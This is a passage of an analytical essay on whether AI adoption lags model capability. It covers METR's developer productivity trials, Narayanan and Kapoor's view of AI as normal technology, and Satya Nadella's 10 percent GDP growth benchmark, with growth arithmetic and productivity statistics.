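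Patel's argument works well against the claim that the models of early 2026 could have replaced most office staff, but it does less to show that adoption is unimportant. Employers have had generations to build the contracts, references, insurance and management that make hiring people routine. They are still working out what an AI agent may access and who is responsible for its mistakes. Patel was also talking about whole jobs, while claims of an overhang mostly concern tasks. A model that can't replace a video editor could still save her several hours a week if she used it.

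Amodei gave good reasons to think that company procedures cause delay, but he did not measure the delay or estimate how much more firms would use AI without it. He also conceded that the models are part of the cause, which differs from OpenAI's message of January 2026 but fits Altman's later admission that much of the problem lay in the product.

### Whether AI made programmers faster

Adoption has gone furthest in programming, so Patel asked whether AI had produced any gains there. He cited a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the trial in July 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

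The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

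The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a margin of error from about 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. The trial measured time, whereas Patel remembered the result as a fall in how much finished code the developers produced.

Unlike its first trial, METR's second trial suggested that AI made developers faster. It began in August 2025, and in February 2026 METR reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits were about 4 percent faster, though the margin of error in both groups included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was likely missing the tasks that AI helped with most. Some developers refused to join because they didn't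 want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

The 2025 result comes from tools that are now far out of date, but it still shows how usage data can mislead. Those developers used AI willingly and thought it was helping them when it was slowing them down. Anyone tracking only their usage would have concluded that the overhang was shrinking.

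Amodei replied to Patel that the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous", since a company under such commercial pressure had no time to fool itself. This is a weak answer to a trial in which capable people misjudged their own speed. He also gave a more informative estimate, that coding models provided a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from 5 percent six months earlier, although by then AI was writing 90 percent of the lines of code at Anthropic. Writing code is only part of making software, and the remaining work limits the total speedup. The same could easily happen in other jobs.

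### Years or decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect those remaining parts to dominate for a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They argued that progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption each have their own speed limit. People and organizations can change only so fast, and in risky settings they have good reason to be slow. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

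They were also unimpressed by claims of record-breaking adoption. A survey found that about 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but many used it so little that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. Trying a chatbot costs much less than buying an early personal computer did, so high user numbers reflect less commitment.

Amodei agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor more than the contrast between years and decades suggests. He, too, thinks that regulation, habit and the need for experiments will delay the benefits of even a brilliant AI. They disagree about whether better AI will loosen those limits. Amodei expects AI to find ways around them or help startups do so. Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace will still depend largely on institutions, because organizations can learn much of what they need to know only by using the technology.

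Software companies are a poor test of this because both sides can accept quick adoption there. A better test would follow hospitals, insurers or freight companies and measure how long they take to rely on AI for a task after models can do it well. It would strongly support Amodei's account if that delay shrank from years to months as models improved, and Narayanan and Kapoor's if the delay stayed about the same for each new generation of models.

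Amodei's forecast of trillions in revenue before 2030 is a rougher test, but it has a deadline. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in roughly $120 billion a year. To reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, they would have to grow about 2.6-fold every year. That is far slower than Anthropic's recent growth, though Amodei said that no company had ever grown so fast at such a size. Missing the target would be evidence against his timing. Reaching it would not prove that businesses in general had adopted AI quickly, because a few industries could supply most of the revenue.

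In August 2026 Amodei wrote on X that by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and that this was "totally on us" (Willison, 2026). He was discussing public distrust of AI and promises like curing cancer. Many took the post to be about business adoption as well, but he was not taking back what he had said on that subject. He thought only real results would win people over. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that an OpenAI employee disagreed, pointing out that drug companies constantly deliver advances and remain among the least trusted businesses.

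Amodei's 2024 essay implies that even if an AI designed a cancer cure tomorrow, patients would still have to wait for trials, approval and manufacturing. He told Patel that the COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, even though governments were rushing.

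## Nadella: AI should show up in economic growth

Amodei cited his own company's revenue as evidence of fast adoption. Nadella has asked for faster growth in the whole economy, which is much harder to produce. In *Satya Nadella*, an interview published in February 2025, the podcaster Patel pointed out that Microsoft's AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, would be ten times as large in about four years if it kept growing at the same pace, and asked what that would look like. Nadella replied that GDP growth had to come first.

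Nadella said that a company declaring it had reached AGI was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%". Benchmark hacking means tuning a model to score well on a test without making it more useful, and world GDP is hard to game in that way.

Nadella expects intelligence to become a cheap and abundant commodity, and he thinks the biggest winners will be the industries that use it rather than the tech companies that sell it. If cheap AI lets banks, factories and hospitals produce more per worker, the economy grows faster and those customers can afford more AI. "When that happens, we'll be fine as an industry," he said.

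Nadella also had a commercial reason to play down AGI announcements. At the time, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. Using economic growth as the test for AGI would have taken that decision away from OpenAI.

In February Nadella had also mentioned 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for the developed world. In March he set a higher threshold, perhaps without meaning to. He told a venture capital firm's annual meeting that AGI would have arrived when "the developed world is growing at 10%", according to the transcript in Madrona's *Inside Microsoft’s AI Bet* (2025). The US economy grew by 2.8 percent in 2024 (GeekWire, 2025). Nadella thought 10 percent might have been the peak rate of the Industrial Revolution, but economic historians put Britain's growth in that period at no more than about 3 percent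 a year. The best-known cases of sustained growth near 10 percent, such as China's after 1980, come from poor countries catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

Nadella supported the benchmark with arithmetic. A company that spends $100 billion on data centers might need to earn roughly $100 billion a year from them, and to do that it would have to create several times as much value for its customers. He concluded that this could not happen without broad economic growth. But it would take far less growth than his benchmark of 10 percent. If customers gained $500 billion, that would be half a percent of a world economy of about $100 trillion.

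### How demanding 10 percent is

OpenAI and Amodei also talk of growth of 10 percent or more, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei's range runs up to 20 percent. Nadella's number is a test rather than a forecast, and he gave no date for passing it. Because growth compounds, these rates lead to very different economies:

| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Years for the economy to double | Size after ten years (start = 100) |
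|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nadella's rough figure for the developed world in 2025 | 35 | 122 |
| 5% | Nadella's lower target for the developed world; top of Moll and Imas's baseline | 14 | 163 |
| 10% | Nadella's benchmark; bottom of OpenAI's and Amodei's ranges | 7 | 259 |
| 20% | Top of Amodei's range | 4 | 619 |

A hypothetical example shows why many economists doubt the higher growth rates. Suppose AI cuts costs by 25 percent on tasks that make up 20 percent of the economy's output. That saves 5 percent of all costs, so the same workers and machines can produce about 5 percent more, a one-time gain. If firms take ten years to adopt AI fully, growth is about half a percentage point higher in each of those years and then returns to its old rate. Acemoglu uses a formula of this kind, as do Aghion and Bunel.

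Raising growth from 2 to 10 percent would take 16 times as much. AI would have to save 8 percent of output every year. For instance, it could cut costs by 40 percent on a fifth of the economy in the first year, but it would then have to find another saving of the same size in the second.

The example leaves out faster research, which is what optimists are mainly counting on. If AI speeds up research, new products and methods could keep arriving, and the gains would continue after ten years. Amodei's figures depend on powerful AI doing this. But the example shows that even a large capability overhang is weak support for a forecast of double-digit growth, because putting existing models to full use would bring a one-time gain. Sustained growth of 10 percent would require models, or the discoveries people make with them, to keep improving very quickly.

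### Slow customers and unfinished products

In the February interview, Nadella expected "change management" to be the slow part. Before personal computers, he said, a multinational company prepared its forecasts by fax. Somebody collected the faxes and circulated a memo, people entered their numbers, and the forecast came out perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Spreadsheets and email replaced that routine. He expects AI to change office work as thoroughly, and compared making that change to "lean" manufacturing, in which factories keep looking for waste to remove. He also thought the law would hold AI back, because a person has to be liable for what an AI does and no society would accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

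In December 2025, Nadella wrote of a "model overhang" and proposed systems to remedy it. According to The Decoder, these systems combine several models with managed memory, access rights and secure use of software tools.

Even a brilliant model can't prepare a sales forecast until somebody connects it to the company's systems. It must be allowed to read the sales accounts but not the payroll. It also has to remember the corrections a manager made last quarter and write the result into the company's spreadsheet. In many offices Microsoft makes these connections, because it supplies the spreadsheet, the email program and often the system that controls access.

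Nadella knew that Microsoft had not finished this work. That same December, The Information reported on an email he had sent to engineering leaders building the consumer version of Copilot. A manager had noted that Google's Gemini chatbot was getting better at working with files in Google Drive, such as summarizing the contents of people's photos. Nadella replied that Copilot's links to Gmail and Outlook "for [the] most part don't really work" and were "not smart". Microsoft declined to comment, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Nadella Not Happy With Copilot Development*, which adds that Nadella had told employees in September that he would delegate some duties to focus on AI products.

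The email was about one consumer product, so it is not evidence about the Copilot that businesses buy. But Outlook is Microsoft's own program, and customer reluctance cannot explain why Copilot worked badly with it. In usage data, someone who tried the feature, found that it failed and went back to searching their inbox would look just like someone who had never learned to use AI.

At Davos a few weeks later, Nadella put most of the responsibility back on customers. He told Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, that "diffusion is everything", according to dig.watch's transcript, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). He said firms that wondered why they saw no immediate productivity gains had to "do the hard work", and that differences between firms would come down to their leaders' will.

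Nadella's example was his own preparation for about 50 meetings at Davos. Field staff used to write notes, which headquarters refined before they reached him, and this process had barely changed since he joined Microsoft in 1992. Now he asks Copilot for a briefing and shares it with colleagues in every department. He thought new firms would find such changes easier because they can organize around AI from the start, which is close to Amodei's view of startups. Large firms already have the data and the customers, but they have far more to change.

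Leadership surely matters, but it is hard to test as an explanation, because anyone can credit or blame the leaders' will once they know whether a firm gained from AI. Nadella had plenty of will, but Copilot's link to Outlook still did not work well.

In a June 2026 essay quoted by The Free Press Journal, Nadella wrote that the real opportunity lay in "building a learning loop on top of models" rather than in picking the best model. In such a loop, a company's own knowledge and its AI improve each other. He turned to cost in another essay on December 6. *Satya Nadella's two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he considers current models capable enough for much everyday office work. Nadella drew on the economist George Stigler's 1961 argument that each extra search for information brings a smaller return, and he argued that firms should likewise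 ask "how much intelligence the task is worth". Microsoft and its customers already use small programs that choose between set options in milliseconds to decide whether a request needs a large model.

This fits badly with OpenAI's measure of the overhang, which equates using less computing with getting less value. A firm that sends its easy work to a small, cheap model would look like a light user by that measure, but Nadella would say it was using AI well. Microsoft also has a financial reason to favor using less computing, since it pays for the computing behind the Copilot subscriptions it sells. It had sold more than 30 million of them for its office software by October 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026).

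### Growth and productivity in late 2026

The US economy is far below Nadella's benchmark. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the official November 5 estimate that labor productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy. Productivity would rise by that much if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. In manufacturing, the annual rate was only 0.3 percent.

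Productivity growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter, so the change over a full year is a better guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports the increase from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026. That is close to the US average since the late 1940s and well below the roughly 3 percent a year of the computer boom. For the economy to grow by 10 percent a year while hours worked grew by 1 percent, productivity would have to grow by about 9 percent, more than four times the latest annual figure.

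It is also unclear whether AI produced much of the 2.1 percent. The Federal Reserve economists attributed the recent pickup to older causes, and one strong quarter since then is not enough to overturn their judgment. The November release did not explain what drove the rise.

The figures also raise a problem for Nadella's argument about price. He said at Davos that growth in any country would be directly correlated with how cheaply it could produce tokens, and that token prices were halving about every three months, a rate that would cut them by about 94 percent in a year. If cheap AI were enough to produce growth, a fall that steep should soon be obvious in the productivity statistics. Something other than price probably held most firms back.

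### What growth can and cannot show

Data center construction counts toward GDP even if no customer ever benefits. Imported chips do not, because GDP excludes imports, so the boost is smaller than the total spending. Nadella acknowledged this problem at Davos, where he called growth from capital spending "a narrow point in time calculation" and said it was most of what the developed world was seeing so far. He said a simple sign of a bubble was people talking only about tech firms. He would rather hear about a successful drug that had reached patients sooner because AI sped up its clinical trial.

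GDP can also miss real benefits. It counts what people pay for, so a free chatbot that explains algebra to a teenager adds almost nothing to it. If her parents then cancel a paid tutor, GDP falls slightly even though she is learning as much as before. This problem affects households more than firms, because a company that produces more with the same staff will usually have higher sales.

A bigger difficulty is timing. Suppose an insurer with 100 employees has ten of them spend a year redesigning how it handles claims. Those ten process no claims, so the firm's output falls by 10 percent. Its hours stay the same, so its measured productivity falls too. The new process is valuable, but the statistics mostly do not count it as output. If it later lets the same 100 people handle 20 percent more claims than they did before the redesign, productivity rises above its old level. Economists call this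 dip and later rise the productivity J-curve, after the shape it makes on a chart. Something similar happened when factories switched to electricity.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after one or two weak years, but companies can also use it to excuse any disappointing result. It applies only if firms are putting a great deal of effort into reorganizing. If most firms still use AI lightly, few can be reorganizing that much, and any gains hidden by the dip can only be modest. The theory also implies that the firms that reorganized earliest should recover first. If after several years they are no more productive than similar firms that changed little, the models were probably less useful than their makers said.

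National growth figures cannot separate these explanations, because slow growth would be expected both if capable models were sitting unused and if the models were not good enough to rely on. Very fast growth would be more informative, since 10 percent a year across the rich world is hard to imagine without an extraordinary technology in wide use. But AI could be one of the most valuable inventions in history and still fall far short of that, with growth of 5 percent, for example, which would fail the test that Nadella set in March 2025.

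The test also measures what firms have done with AI rather than what AI can do. An AI that could do any job a person can would not count as AGI until businesses had used it, and by Amodei's account that might take years.

By November 2026, Nadella himself had become more interested in who would benefit. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes a report by The Verge in which he called himself "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI matters, "at an economy level". He said the most important issue was how an economy could spread the technology broadly, and he worried that a single AI model could learn every business and leave one dominant firm. Microsoft competes with the companies he had in mind, including Anthropic, which he named. Still, his original benchmark doesn't address this worry, because an economy could meet it by growing 10 percent a year even if one AI company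 did most of the work.
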